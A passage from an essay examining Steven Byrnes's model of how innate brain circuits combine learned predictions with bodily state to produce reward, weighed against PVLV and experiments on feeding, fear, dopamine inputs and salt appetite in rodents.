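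| Thought | k | h | n | s | Final valence | Next guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake, with the circuits deferring | 0 | any | any | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Eating cake now, hungry | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.53 |
| Eating cake now, nauseous | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.37 |
| Ordering cake for next week, nauseous | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.486 |

Nausea changes the verdict on eating cake from 0.5 to −0.8 within a single cycle, although neither learned number has changed. The guess falls only afterwards, to 0.5 + 0.1 × (−0.8 − 0.5) = 0.37. This lower guess may or may not carry over to days without nausea. Nausea is part of the context, so with enough experience the assessor could learn separate values for cake when ill and when well.

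The last row follows another of Byrnes's examples. A nauseous person finds ordering a cake for next week slightly disgusting, even though they know they will have recovered by then. They can still place the order if the valence guess outweighs the disgust. With full override, the verdict would be −0.2 and they would not order the cake.

The predicted sweetness did not fall in any of these cases, and the same loop could also sustain a fear of the spider under the bed. A lasting fear of unseen spiders seemed to require a forecast that survives repeated false alarms. If a fixed circuit defers whenever no spider is visible, a thought about spiders produces no error and the forecast does not change. If the circuit instead imposes a zero after a long enough wait, as the enzyme circuit does, false alarms will gradually lower the forecast. The model does not specify how long each circuit waits, so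 it can accommodate both lasting fears and fears that fade.

The term (h − n)s corresponds roughly to what Byrnes calls hedonic tone, or pleasure and displeasure. His 2023 *Valence series Appendix A* identifies hedonic tone with what the fixed circuits contribute before they combine it with the guess. On this account, a person can want something without liking it, since a strong positive guess can outweigh mild displeasure on the way to the sweater. Byrnes gave the appendix perhaps a 30 per cent chance of turning out to be importantly wrong within a year or two.

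One reader of the appendix could not see how a hardwired signal could respond to an email from a close friend or the successful end of a research project. Byrnes answered that dozens to hundreds of learned assessors feed into the signal, and in April 2026 he added a note taking some of the blame for the misunderstanding. His answer explains how the email could have an effect, but not which innate signal it would predict.

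### Is the verdict reward or value?

When k is 0, the fixed circuits return the guess unchanged. A reader asked Byrnes whether all the information then comes from the learned side, even though the signal travels through the Steering Subsystem, and he said that it basically does. If reward is a final judgement and not a forecast, the returned guess is value routed through the hypothalamus or brainstem, not reward.

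Byrnes accepts much of this. He describes the final valence as a "weird mixture" of value function and reward function. It resembles reward when a person stubs a toe, and value when the person is climbing the stairs to get a sweater.

A little algebra separates the two parts. Suppose one thought follows another, the new thought has a guess of g′, and the fixed circuits issue a verdict of v′. Byrnes's model corrects the earlier guess towards v′. The textbook rule, without discounting, corrects it towards r + g′. The two rules make the same correction if

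r = v′ − g′

In this translation, the reward is the verdict minus the guess. It is zero on the stairs and whenever the circuits defer. In the table, it is 0.3 for the hungry person and −1.3 for the nauseous one about to eat. Byrnes says more generally that his version and the textbook version can each reproduce the other if the reward function is allowed to depend on value.

Under this translation, once the hungry person's guess has risen to 0.8, eating the cake yields r = 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, even though the cake is as good as ever. A reward defined this way shrinks as the outcome becomes familiar, just as a prediction error does. Researchers would therefore have great difficulty telling the two apart using dopamine recordings.

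The textbook value is also a forecast of the sum of all future rewards, whereas Byrnes's valence guess approximates only the next override. He prefers his version because a stubbed toe that hurts for 40 seconds does not seem twice as bad afterwards as one that hurts for 20. This is weak evidence, since memory could shorten the pain in other ways. The difference disappears in games like Go, where the only reward comes at the end.

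A loop that only deferred would have no connection to the world. The verdict would always equal the guess, so the error would be zero whether the guess was 0.5 or −0.9. Overrides connect the guess to the world. If each override imposes a value of 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, a guess that starts at 0.5 reaches 0.83 after ten overrides, no matter how long the circuits defer on the same thought in between.

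An override can also depend on a learned forecast, such as the predicted sweetness in the formula. That forecast needs its own anchor, the taste of real food. The anchoring experience may have happened long ago. Byrnes notes that someone alone in bed can laugh at a funny memory. He counts this as a positive override because innate laughter circuits respond to a mixture of bodily arousal and calm, and the memory can trigger both.

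Even an anchored loop might oscillate. One reader noted that a predictor with a 0.3-second delay would make no error if its output rose and fell every 0.3 seconds, so zero error does not guarantee a sensible forecast. Byrnes agreed about the error but replied that a predictor whose connections change slowly will give a steady output for a steady thought, and that people don't get goosebumps that come and go several times a second. He has reasoned through the circuit but not simulated it, so its stability remains an assumption.

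Daydreams raise a related difficulty. Vividly imagining a mouthful of prinsesstårta ought to activate the concept of eating it more strongly than looking up the nearest cash machine to buy eggs to bake one. If the scorecard responds to the concept, it is unclear why anyone would get as far as the cash machine. Byrnes answers that people can tell a plan from a fantasy, so something in the cortex must distinguish them, and the assessors learn early in life that plans lead to the real thing more often than fantasies do. He does not claim to know what the distinguishing signal is.

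The model therefore computes reward from predictions, rather than relabelling learned value as reward, only when an override uses an assessor other than the valence guess. Byrnes thinks such overrides mostly concern the near future. He argues that rodents rely on the valence guess alone for decisions whose consequences are more than a few seconds away, but he suspects that the other assessors play some part in longer human plans. So moving a fork toward the mouth could bring reward in this strict sense, while the idea of phoning a bakery depends mainly on learned value.

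de Font Reaulx draws the line differently in a set of slides from 2026 on what the slides call the puzzle of reward. There, reward signals are evidence about a further quantity, "basic value", which the mind represents as its goal. On this reading a verdict need not be final to count as reward. It only has to carry new evidence, which an override does and a repeated guess does not.

### How the model changed, and a rival

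Byrnes has revised the mechanism repeatedly. In *Inner alignment in the brain* (2020), he divided the brain into a neocortex, which learns and plans, and "subcortical" structures, which calculate reward. He already held that the neocortex also sends information down to these structures, and asked what that information was for. In an update a year later, he replaced "subcortex" with "hypothalamus and brainstem" and grouped almost everything else with the neocortex. This moved the amygdala and striatum to the learning side, where he now places the Thought Assessors.

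*Big picture of phasic dopamine* (2021) centered on loops that run from the cortex through the basal ganglia and the thalamus, a relay in the middle of the brain, and back to the cortex. Byrnes proposed that some loops learn from the general reward for things like food and pain, and others from rewards tailored to one subsystem. A third group, which includes a loop in the amygdala that learns when to flinch, learns by supervision. One of these forecasts the upcoming reward, and the brain uses that forecast to compute the prediction error. He concluded that no part of the brain does temporal-difference learning.

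In January 2023 he added a warning that the article has "important errors", which he said mostly concern how the brain's anatomy implements the big picture. But he has also changed the algorithm, and now describes the long-term predictor as a hybrid of temporal-difference and supervised learning.

He first published the series in 2022 and rewrote much of its anatomy in July 2024, admitting he had been confused about a lot of it. He cut most of a passage on differences among dopamine neurons after the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw corrected him about one finding. He also renamed the fixed circuits' output from "ground-truth value, a.k.a. reward" to "actual valence". In January 2026 he explained the loop at greater length and withdrew a claim about what makes a plan feel more real than an idle thought. In May he rewrote the comparison with textbook reinforcement learning.

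Byrnes moved the parts to different places in the brain in these revisions, but he kept the idea that learned information goes down to innate circuits and a judgment comes back up. That idea has survived a good deal of correction partly because the anatomy has not constrained it very tightly.

The 2021 denial of temporal-difference learning was based on PVLV ("primary value, learned value"), a model from Randall O'Reilly's group. *A systems-neuroscience model of phasic dopamine*, by Mollick and colleagues (2020), presents its fullest version. PVLV divides the dopamine response between two learning systems. The ventral striatum learns when a reward such as juice is due and inhibits the dopamine neurons at that moment, so the expected juice causes no burst. The amygdala learns which cues go with reward and excites the dopamine neurons when one appears. In Schultz's monkeys, the amygdala would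 produce the burst at the light and the ventral striatum would prevent one at the juice, without any chain of forecasts leading back from the juice to the light.

Some evidence supports keeping the two separate. As *Big picture of phasic dopamine* points out, the response to the light grows faster during training than the response to the juice fades. Separate learners can easily produce this mismatch, whereas Byrnes took simple temporal-difference learning to imply that the two changes happen at the same rate.

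In both PVLV and Byrnes's current model, innate signals train the amygdala and striatum to make predictions, which the models use to explain dopamine activity. In PVLV, the amygdala's learned response to a cue drives the dopamine burst fairly directly. But in Byrnes's model, fixed circuits first weigh the prediction against the state of the body before signaling the dopamine neurons, and the result can be negative even when the prediction is promising.

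Testing an animal that has learned to like a sweet food and then falls ill could help distinguish Byrnes's model from PVLV. If the animal's dopamine response to the food's cue reversed before it had tasted the food while ill, Byrnes's fixed circuits would explain the reversal without further assumptions, whereas PVLV could explain it only if the illness acted on the amygdala or the dopamine neurons by some additional route. Experiments on salt-deprived rats come close to this test. The anatomy also matters because Byrnes's model requires the amygdala and striatum to send their outputs to hypothalamic and brainstem circuits that can combine them with signals from the body.

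## The pathways from cortex, striatum and amygdala to the hypothalamus and brainstem

Anatomists have traced nerve fibres from the cortex, striatum and amygdala to the hypothalamus and brainstem, and others from there to the dopamine neurons. It is much harder to establish what signals the fibres carry, and whether the cells that receive them perform the fixed calculation Byrnes assigns to them.

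### The accumbens and the lateral hypothalamus

One well-studied route starts in the nucleus accumbens, the main part of the ventral striatum. Cells in its outer zone, the shell, send fibres to the lateral hypothalamus, which helps control eating. Rats and mice eat intensely when a drug silences the shell, so the shell seems to restrain eating. In *Accumbal D1R Neurons Projecting to Lateral Hypothalamus Authorize Feeding*, O'Connor, Kremer and colleagues (2015) identified the cells responsible.

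Researchers injected a tracer into the lateral hypothalamus of mice, where fibres take it up and carry it back to their cell bodies. Most accumbens cells are of two types, D1 and D2, which have different dopamine receptors. In mice with fluorescent D1 cells, 1,173 of the 1,246 traced cells in the accumbens shell were D1 cells. In mice with fluorescent D2 cells, only 29 of 593 traced cells were D2 cells. The researchers then made the D1 fibres sensitive to light and recorded from cells in slices of the lateral hypothalamus. A flash of light produced an inhibitory current in 15 of 27 cells, compared with 5 of 29 when they tested D2 fibres. The D1 fibres release GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter.

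The researchers also recorded from nine D1 cells in live mice that were licking a fatty liquid. Five of the cells fired significantly less when a bout of licking began, and eight fired more when it ended. Silencing the D1 cells made well-fed mice drink more and made a sudden light and sound less likely to interrupt them. Activating the D1 fibres in the lateral hypothalamus made mice stop eating abruptly, even when hungry. Inhibiting the hypothalamic GABA cells that these fibres contact also made mice stop eating.

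Firing in the shell therefore suppresses eating, and a pause in firing allows it. This suppression can depend on learning. O'Connor and colleagues cite earlier recordings in which some shell cells began to fire faster when rats received a food that training had made aversive.

This is good evidence that a region Byrnes assigns to the Learning Subsystem can influence innate feeding circuits from moment to moment. But in his model the fixed circuits have final control, whereas here activity from the accumbens overrode a mouse's hunger. He could answer that the hypothalamus was deferring to the learned signal, or that artificial stimulation is stronger than anything the accumbens normally sends. Either might be true, and the experiment measured eating rather than reward, so it isn't strong evidence for or against the model.

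The lateral hypothalamus also receives inhibitory fibres from the extended amygdala, a band of cells continuous with the central amygdala. In 2013, Jennings, Rizzi and colleagues found that these fibres mainly suppress hypothalamic cells that release glutamate, the brain's main excitatory transmitter. This suppression makes mice eat more. Two inhibitory routes into the same region can therefore have opposite effects on eating, because they end on different cells. A review, *The Melanin-Concentrating Hormone as an Integrative Peptide Driving Motivated Behaviors*, describes another route from the accumbens shell. It runs through glutamate cells at the front of the lateral hypothalamus to cells at the rear that make melanin-concentrating hormone.

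The lateral hypothalamus also sends fibres back to the accumbens. According to the review *The nucleus accumbens shell*, they preferentially contact D1 cells, the type that projects to the lateral hypothalamus. Byrnes's model needs such a return path to train the Thought Assessors. But the review describes these fibres as carrying information about the body's energy supply, which in Byrnes's terms would make them context rather than a supervisory signal.

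### The central amygdala and the prefrontal cortex

The central amygdala sends mostly inhibitory fibres to the hypothalamus and to the periaqueductal gray, a column of midbrain cells that organises defensive behaviour. In 1988, Joseph LeDoux and colleagues studied rats that had learned to expect a shock after a sound. The rats froze and their blood pressure rose when they heard the sound. Damage to the lateral hypothalamus removed only the rise in blood pressure, while damage to part of the periaqueductal gray removed only the freezing.

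A learned fear therefore produces different innate reactions through different lower centres, much as Byrnes describes. But he proposes a separate predictor for each reaction, and these results fit equally well with the amygdala sending a single prediction of danger to both centres.

Tovote and colleagues traced the freezing pathway in more detail in mice in 2016. Cells in the central amygdala inhibit local inhibitory cells in the periaqueductal gray. This releases excitatory cells there, which activate the lower brainstem and make the mouse freeze. The amygdala therefore triggers freezing by removing inhibition, as a pause in accumbens firing does for eating.

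The medial prefrontal cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, sends excitatory fibres to the hypothalamus. Kataoka and colleagues showed in 2020 that one group of these fibres raises a rat's body temperature, heart rate and blood pressure when the rat faces a dominant one. The fibres run from a small area at the base of the medial prefrontal cortex to the dorsomedial hypothalamus, where they release glutamate. Removing the pathway weakened these responses and the rat's avoidance of the dominant rat, but did not disturb its body temperature or circulation at rest.

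This result is more relevant to Byrnes's claim than the feeding experiments are, because a rat cannot recognize another rat as dominant from a simple taste or pain. The cortex can evidently drive an innate bodily reaction to a social situation. But these fibres run directly from the cortex to the hypothalamus, whereas Byrnes places the main Thought Assessors in the striatum and amygdala. To fit his model, this part of the cortex would have to act as an assessor itself or receive the output of one. The genome could plausibly connect a whole cortical area to the hypothalamus, even though it could not specify which cells will come to represent a particular rival.

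### What reaches the dopamine neurons

An evaluation made in the hypothalamus can drive learning elsewhere in the brain through dopamine only if it reaches the dopamine neurons. *Whole-Brain Mapping of Direct Inputs to Midbrain Dopamine Neurons* (Watabe-Uchida, Zhu and colleagues, 2012) mapped the cells that contact these neurons directly, using the rabies virus, which spreads backwards from a neuron to the neurons that send it signals.

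Rabies virus normally keeps spreading from neuron to neuron, so the researchers used a version that lacked a protein it needs to spread and could not enter ordinary mouse cells. They injected mice with two helper viruses that supplied the missing protein and a receptor that let the altered virus in, but only in dopamine neurons. Two weeks later they injected the altered rabies virus, which made infected cells glow green. It entered the dopamine neurons, crossed to the cells contacting them and stopped there, because those cells lacked the protein. After another week, the researchers counted the green cells across the brain.

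In 12 mice, the virus labeled an average of about 6,100 input cells per mouse, roughly seven for every dopamine neuron it started from. Control mice, whose dopamine neurons could not use the helper viruses, averaged only 87 glowing cells outside the injected area.

The striatum contained more input cells than any other region. Most of the striatal cells that projected to the VTA were in the accumbens, and the lateral hypothalamus was the VTA's largest source of input within the hypothalamus and nearby basal forebrain. The substantia nigra pars compacta, a neighbouring group of dopamine neurons, received more input from the dorsal (upper) striatum and from cortical areas for movement and touch. Both groups received strong input from the central amygdala, the periaqueductal gray and the parabrachial nucleus, a brainstem centre that relays taste, pain and signals from the internal organs.

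Many of these regions control the body's automatic responses. Watabe-Uchida and colleagues suggest that dopamine neurons may receive copies of commands to the body and use them in place of information about expected reward. For example, a copy of a command to salivate could indicate that food is coming. The researchers did not test this suggestion, which is close to Byrnes's idea that forecasts of innate reactions help determine reward.

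*Dopamine neurons projecting to the posterior striatum form an anatomically distinct subclass* (Menegas, Bergan and colleagues, 2015) later mapped the inputs to dopamine neurons, grouping the neurons by where they send their fibres. Most groups had similar inputs, including dense clusters of cells in the ventral striatum, but neurons projecting to the rear of the striatum received relatively little input from the ventral striatum and more from other regions, including the subthalamic nucleus, a small centre involved in movement. The review *Transsynaptic viral tools in neural circuit analysis* instead emphasises that VTA neurons with different targets receive input from different sources. Because inputs can overlap heavily and still differ in proportion, these maps imply neither the single verdict in Byrnes's simplest account nor a set of separate ones.

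Tian, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Distributed and mixed information in monosynaptic inputs to dopamine neurons*, combined the rabies method with light-sensitive proteins to identify input cells while recording from awake animals. This allowed them to study what each input carries, which a map of inputs does not show. Single input cells in several regions carried a mixture of information about reward and predicted reward, whereas many models, including the one by Schultz and colleagues, had assumed separate inputs for each. Many of the cells already signalled part of the prediction error.

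Amo, Uchida and Watabe-Uchida (2023), in *Glutamate inputs send prediction error of reward but not negative value*, measured the combined excitatory input to dopamine neurons in the VTA of mice. They used a fluorescent glutamate sensor on these neurons and a dopamine sensor in the ventral striatum. The mice learned that different smells predicted different chances of water. Glutamate release in response to a smell was greater when the chance of water was higher. The response to the water itself was smaller when the water was more expected, and release dipped when expected water did not come. When one smell predicted another, the first reduced the response to the second. Dopamine release followed the same pattern, which matches the temporal-difference error.

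Unpleasant events increased glutamate release onto the dopamine neurons but lowered dopamine activity, so inhibitory inputs must have outweighed the excitatory ones. Opioid painkillers made the dopamine response less negative without changing the glutamate signal.

These results make it unlikely that a pure reward signal, r, reaches the dopamine neurons along one set of fibres. This is compatible with Byrnes's account, in which the final valence already mixes learned and innate information. But it makes the fixed computation harder to find by recording from the lateral hypothalamus. Some of the subtraction happens before signals reach the dopamine neurons, so a cell that responds less to expected food may be signalling a prediction error rather than the fixed computation's output.

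### Ventral pallidum and lateral habenula

The accumbens can also influence dopamine neurons indirectly, for example by inhibiting the ventral pallidum, a region just behind it that sends both inhibitory and excitatory fibres to the VTA. When the accumbens inhibits the pallidum's inhibitory cells, the dopamine neurons can fire more easily. The excitatory fibres can raise dopamine directly. Amo and colleagues activated glutamate fibres from the ventral pallidum and two other regions at once, and this evoked dopamine release in the striatum.

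Another route passes through the lateral habenula, a small structure above the midbrain. In 2007, Masayuki Matsumoto and Okihide Hikosaka recorded from it while monkeys looked at targets that signalled reward or no reward. Habenula cells fired more when the target signalled no reward and less when it signalled reward, the opposite of dopamine neurons. Electrically stimulating the habenula suppressed the dopamine neurons. The habenula acts largely through a group of inhibitory cells in the brainstem, the rostromedial tegmental area.

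The habenula cannot be the source of the whole prediction error. Amo and colleagues point out that when events turn out better than expected, dopamine neurons begin to fire before habenula cells fall quiet. Destroying the inhibitory cells between the habenula and the dopamine neurons mainly disrupts dopamine responses to unpleasant events.

The amygdala has little or no direct connection to the lateral habenula. Mollick and colleagues, working on PVLV, found this odd and proposed that the amygdala's signal travels through the ventral striatum. Byrnes considers it natural because, on his account, the amygdala sends its predictions to the hypothalamus and brainstem, which assess them and then signal the habenula. Both the lateral hypothalamus and the ventral pallidum send fibres to the habenula, so the lack of a strong direct connection from the amygdala fits either explanation.

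### Hunger and thirst neurons that respond early

The hypothalamus receives information about meals before they happen. AgRP neurons, named after a protein they release, are a small group of cells near the base of the hypothalamus that become active when an animal lacks energy. Artificially activating them makes a well-fed mouse eat. *Two subsystems* links them to Byrnes's innate rule for undernourishment, which also reduces sensitivity to pain.

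In 2015, Chen and colleagues recorded from AgRP neurons through an optical fibre in freely moving mice. When a hungry mouse detected food, the neurons' activity fell within seconds, before the mouse had taken a bite. The fall was larger for tastier food and depended on how hungry the mouse was. Researchers had expected the activity to fall gradually as a meal restored the body's energy.

In the same year, Betley and colleagues also saw the activity of AgRP neurons fall at cues associated with food. Mice learned to avoid flavours and places paired with artificial activation of these neurons, and to prefer those paired with silencing them. A fall in AgRP activity therefore works as a kind of reward by relieving something unpleasant. If the fall at the sight of food also has this effect, food is rewarding before it supplies any energy.

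That reward would be based on a forecast, but the forecast might be innate. Su, Alhadeff and Betley tested the role of learning in 2017 and found that the sight, smell or taste of food lowered AgRP activity only briefly, whereas calories lowered it for much longer and in proportion to their number. After a single experience of a food's calories, sensory contact with that food was enough to produce a fast, anticipatory fall in activity.

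These findings match several features of Byrnes's long-term predictor. A learned forecast changes an innate signal, and a later measurement from the body confirms or cancels the change and trains the forecast. The findings do not show that the forecast comes from the striatum or amygdala. Garfield and colleagues (2016) traced the immediate source of the inhibition to GABA cells in the dorsomedial hypothalamus, which respond to food cues, but the learning could happen several steps upstream of those cells.

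It is also unclear what the fall in AgRP activity means, because the neurons' effect on hunger evidently outlasts their firing. Zachary Knight's group, which had made the 2015 fibre recordings with Chen, later found that activating the neurons briefly before food was available made mice eat for tens of minutes afterwards. This may explain why a mouse doesn't lose interest in food when the sight of it silences the neurons. Their activity at one moment therefore does not directly measure how much the animal wants food or how unpleasant its hunger is.

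Thirst has a similar early signal. Drinking relieves thirst well before water has restored the blood to normal. In 2016, Zimmerman and colleagues recorded from thirst-promoting cells in the subfornical organ, a small structure near the hypothalamus that samples the blood. The cells' activity fell as soon as a thirsty mouse drank, and rose when a mouse ate, before the food could have made its blood more concentrated. Signals from the mouth caused these changes, and the cells combined those signals with information about the blood.

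The activity of the thirst cells reflects what the blood will soon be like, so it is a kind of forecast. But an innate rule could produce that forecast, because water in the mouth has reliably meant water in the blood throughout evolution. Keramati and Gutkin's proposal that taste stands in for a later change in the body requires only such a rule. AgRP neurons give Byrnes better support, because one meal can change what they respond to. The mouse still has to see, smell or taste something, though, and none of these experiments tested whether the neurons respond to food that an animal only remembers or imagines.

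### Prediction, command or gain

A tracer can show that a fibre from the accumbens reaches the lateral hypothalamus, but not what signal it carries. The signal could be a prediction that eating will go well or badly, a command to stop, or a gain control that changes how strongly the receiving cells respond to their other inputs.

If the D1 fibres carry a prediction that food will taste bad, their firing should vary with the food, even when the mouse is not about to start or stop eating. If they carry a command, their firing should vary with the action, whatever the food. If they only scale hunger up or down, they should have little effect in an animal that is not hungry.

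O'Connor and colleagues found that silencing the D1 cells made well-fed mice drink more, which is evidence against the cells only scaling the effect of hunger. The cells fire less when licking starts and more when it stops, which suggests that their signal is a command. The response to a food that rats had learned to dislike suggests a prediction instead, but rats also tend to stop eating food they dislike, so a command could explain it too. Distinguishing the two would require recordings from animals that keep eating while expecting something unpleasant.

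For some of Byrnes's predictors, such as the one behind the golfer's flinch, the same signal serves both functions. His model is distinctive because the receiving circuit can let the signal take effect, block it or even reverse its effect, depending on the body's state. An experimenter could test this by activating the same fibres in different bodily states. O'Connor and colleagues came close to this test when they activated the D1 fibres in fed and hungry mice, but the mice stopped eating in both conditions, as they would if the signal were a simple command.

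### Routes that bypass the hypothalamus

Watabe-Uchida and colleagues' map also supports an objection to Byrnes. It shows that the accumbens, the central amygdala and parts of the frontal cortex all send fibres directly to dopamine neurons. If learned signals can drive these neurons on their own, as the amygdala's do in PVLV, the brain may not need fixed circuits to evaluate those signals first.

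Byrnes's model easily explains some of these projections. It computes the dopamine signal by subtracting the earlier valence guess from the verdict, so the guess has to reach the hypothalamus or brainstem somehow. Fibres from the accumbens are inhibitory, which fits a signal that is subtracted.

It is uncertain how strongly the direct fibres from the striatum affect dopamine neurons. Before the map appeared, two groups activated striatal fibres with light and found that the fibres acted almost entirely on other cells near the dopamine neurons. Watabe-Uchida and colleagues found that the striatal cells which contact dopamine neurons form small clusters and differ in shape from those which contact the neighbouring GABA cells. They suggest that the earlier experiments may have missed this subset, but concede that its connections could be mostly silent. Counting input cells does not measure the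 strength of the input, because one cell may make many strong connections and another only a few weak ones.

The VTA contains glutamate and GABA neurons as well as dopamine neurons. *A Whole-Brain Connectivity Map of VTA and SNc Glutamatergic and GABAergic Neurons* reports that these cells also receive input from the accumbens, cortex, hypothalamus and periaqueductal gray. They could combine forebrain predictions with signals from the body and pass the result to neighboring dopamine neurons. Because the VTA is in the brainstem, Byrnes could count this as part of the Steering Subsystem's calculation.

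This answer would be too easy if it meant that any learned signal reaching the VTA counted in his favour. The real disagreement is about how the inputs combine. The formula used earlier to illustrate an override multiplied predicted sweetness, s, by hunger minus nausea, h − n. A dopamine neuron that merely added its inputs would behave differently. Take an animal with no hunger and full nausea, so that h − n = −1:

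| Food | Predicted sweetness, s | Multiplied: (h − n)s | Added: (h − n) + s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | 0.8 | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| Dry bread | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.9 |

With multiplication, nausea makes cake the worse of the two, whereas with addition it lowers both scores by the same amount and cake stays ahead, however ill the animal feels. Direct fibres whose effects add to those from the hypothalamus could therefore make a sick animal less interested in food generally, but could not reverse its preferences. A reversal would require a gate somewhere that the body's state can open or close. The gate could be in the hypothalamus, as Byrnes supposes, in the VTA, or in the amygdala, which also receives information about the body. The existing maps show that these locations are possible, but not which one contains the gate.

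### A hypothalamus that learns

The other objection concerns the word "fixed". If the hypothalamus learns from experience, it may not belong in the Steering Subsystem.

In 2017, Sharpe and colleagues played rats a sound that predicted food. When the researchers used light to silence the GABA cells of the lateral hypothalamus during the sound, the rats learned much less about it. Silencing the cells in rats that had already learned reduced their response to the sound. The sound has no innate meaning, so these cells contribute to the kind of learning that Byrnes assigns to the cortex, striatum and amygdala.

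The experiment does not show where the brain stores the association. The lateral hypothalamus sends fibres to the VTA, so silencing it could have deprived other regions of a signal they need for learning. The amygdala might also send a learned prediction through these hypothalamic cells to drive behaviour, in which case silencing them would block the response without affecting the memory. To show that the hypothalamus itself had learned, researchers would need to find connections there that changed for one sound and not for another.

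Connections in the lateral hypothalamus can change. Thoeni, Loureiro and colleagues (*Depression of Accumbal to Lateral Hypothalamic Synapses Gates Overeating*, 2020) studied the connection through which D1 cells restrain eating. According to the review *The Integrated Function of the Lateral Hypothalamus in Energy Homeostasis*, this connection weakens for a prolonged period after food restriction or a high-fat diet. Mice then eat more and for longer, even when they have enough energy.

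Byrnes accepts that the hypothalamus changes with experience. He compares this to a computer program changing its own settings according to built-in rules. One such rule might make an animal more aggressive after it wins many fights. His definition of learning from scratch also allows for such changes, since the hypothalamus regulates the body from birth.

The comparison fits Thoeni and colleagues' result well. A period of hunger or rich food adjusts one general restraint on eating, and evolution could have built in the rule for adjusting it. The comparison doesn't fit a stored link between food and an arbitrary sound. If later work finds such links within the lateral hypothalamus, Byrnes would have to count some of its cells as learned predictors and draw his boundary between cell types rather than between regions. He could also no longer assume that f stays the same throughout life. An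 animal's response to a cue could then change because of a change in its forecast or in the rule for evaluating it, and experimenters would need to hold one steady to measure the other.

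## Salt appetite and other sudden changes in what a prediction is worth

An experimenter can change an animal's bodily state overnight and present a familiar cue before the animal has learned anything new, so that its prediction stays the same. Salt suits this purpose because laboratory rats get plenty of sodium in their food, and an adult rat may never have needed more.

### The Dead Sea salt experiment

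Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 rats with three metal levers that slid out of the walls of a cage. One lever came out with a tone, and a tube then squirted salt water into the rat's mouth. The water contained 9 per cent sodium chloride, about as much as the Dead Sea and three times as much as seawater. Another lever came out of the opposite wall with a different sound and predicted sugar water. The control lever predicted nothing. The rats received the liquids whether or not they touched a lever.

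The rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall. After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected them with two drugs that imitate the brain's signals of sodium shortage. The next day they presented the levers without liquid. The rats had never experienced a sodium shortage before, and salt this strong had only disgusted them.

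When the salt lever first appeared, the rats went straight to it, then sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it down more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They treated the sugar lever as before and still ignored the control lever, so the drugs had not simply made them more active. Over 80 per cent of the rats also responded to the salt lever with the tongue and paw movements that rats make when something tastes good.

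The researchers let the rats taste the salt again only after that. The rats showed 40 times as many signs of pleasure as on any earlier day and less than half as many signs of disgust, but the lever did not become any more attractive. Five days later, when their sodium balance had recovered, the lever partly repelled them again, although they had not tasted the 9 per cent solution since the test day.

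Neither of the other levers predicted a different unpleasant taste, so this experiment alone cannot show that the change was confined to salt. In earlier studies, though, rats short of sodium selectively drank a bitter or sour flavour that they had once tasted mixed with salt, even when the drink no longer contained any salt.

Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that many neurons make after strong activity, in another 21 rats divided among four conditions. When sodium-depleted rats saw the salt lever, Fos rose 1,700 per cent above its normal level in part of the accumbens shell, more than 600 per cent in the front half of the ventral pallidum, and more than 450 per cent in the VTA. Depletion without the lever produced smaller increases in fewer regions. The groups were small, and Fos measurements cannot distinguish a region that produced the new evaluation of the lever from one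 that responded to that evaluation or to the excitement of gnawing the lever.

Tindell and colleagues, from the same laboratory, had avoided part of this problem in 2009 by recording from the ventral pallidum and using tones instead of levers. A rat cannot walk up to a tone, so approaching the cue could not explain the firing. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009) report in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* that only the sugar tone produced strong firing before depletion. After depletion, and before the rats had tasted salt again, the salt tone produced at least as much firing as the sugar tone. Firing did not increase for the sugar tone or for a meaningless one. Zhang and colleagues add that a neuron's firing rate cannot fall below zero. The firing could therefore show that an unwanted cue had become wanted without showing that its value had crossed from negative to positive.

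### A stored value and a fresh verdict

To illustrate with a made-up formula, suppose a fixed circuit computes reward by multiplying the predicted taste of salt by the body's need for it, which runs from −1 for too much salt to +1 for a severe shortage. If predicted salt is 0.9, the reward in the normal state is 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9. If the need changes to +1 overnight, the reward at the first cue is +0.9, even though the prediction is the same.

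A learner that stores a single number for the lever starts the day at −0.9 and has to taste the salt before that number can turn positive. Suppose the taste is now worth +1 and each tasting closes a fifth of the gap:

| Tastings in the new state | Stored value | Fresh verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.9 | +0.9 |
| 1 | −0.52 | +0.9 |
| 2 | −0.22 | +0.9 |
| 3 | +0.03 | +0.9 |

The learner's stored value turns positive only after the third tasting, but the rats approached the lever before the first. Presenting the lever without salt would not have made the value positive either. Ten such presentations would have raised it only to about −0.10.

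In PVLV, the amygdala drives dopamine fairly directly, so the model would need an extra route for the body's state to reverse the response to the lever. Mollick told Byrnes that signals about the body can reach the ventral striatum through the hypothalamus and prefrontal cortex. Byrnes doubts that this is enough. A rat salivates in anticipation of salt whether it needs salt or has had too much, so the same learned reaction can be a good sign or a bad one.

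Robinson and Berridge did not measure dopamine, but Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024) did, in rats that had learned that a cue predicted food (*Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*). Once the rats had eaten their fill, the cue triggered less dopamine release in the accumbens, with no further pairing of cue and food. This is weaker evidence than the salt experiment that the brain computes the cue's value afresh, because fullness is a familiar state, and a rat's stored values could have come to account for it over hundreds of meals.

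Byrnes raises a similar doubt about the salt experiment itself in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024). The rats may occasionally have been slightly short of salt while growing up, and their feed probably tasted slightly salty. A value predictor that accounts for the body's state could have learned from this that salt is good when the body is short of it, and generalised from a faintly salty taste to an extremely salty one. He thinks this is less likely than an innate rule but worth checking.

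### When rats have to taste first

In other experiments, rats fail to draw a conclusion that looks just as easy. Bernard Balleine and Anthony Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. They then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and tested them with the lever and chain disconnected. The rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain, although only the lever had ever delivered a drink.

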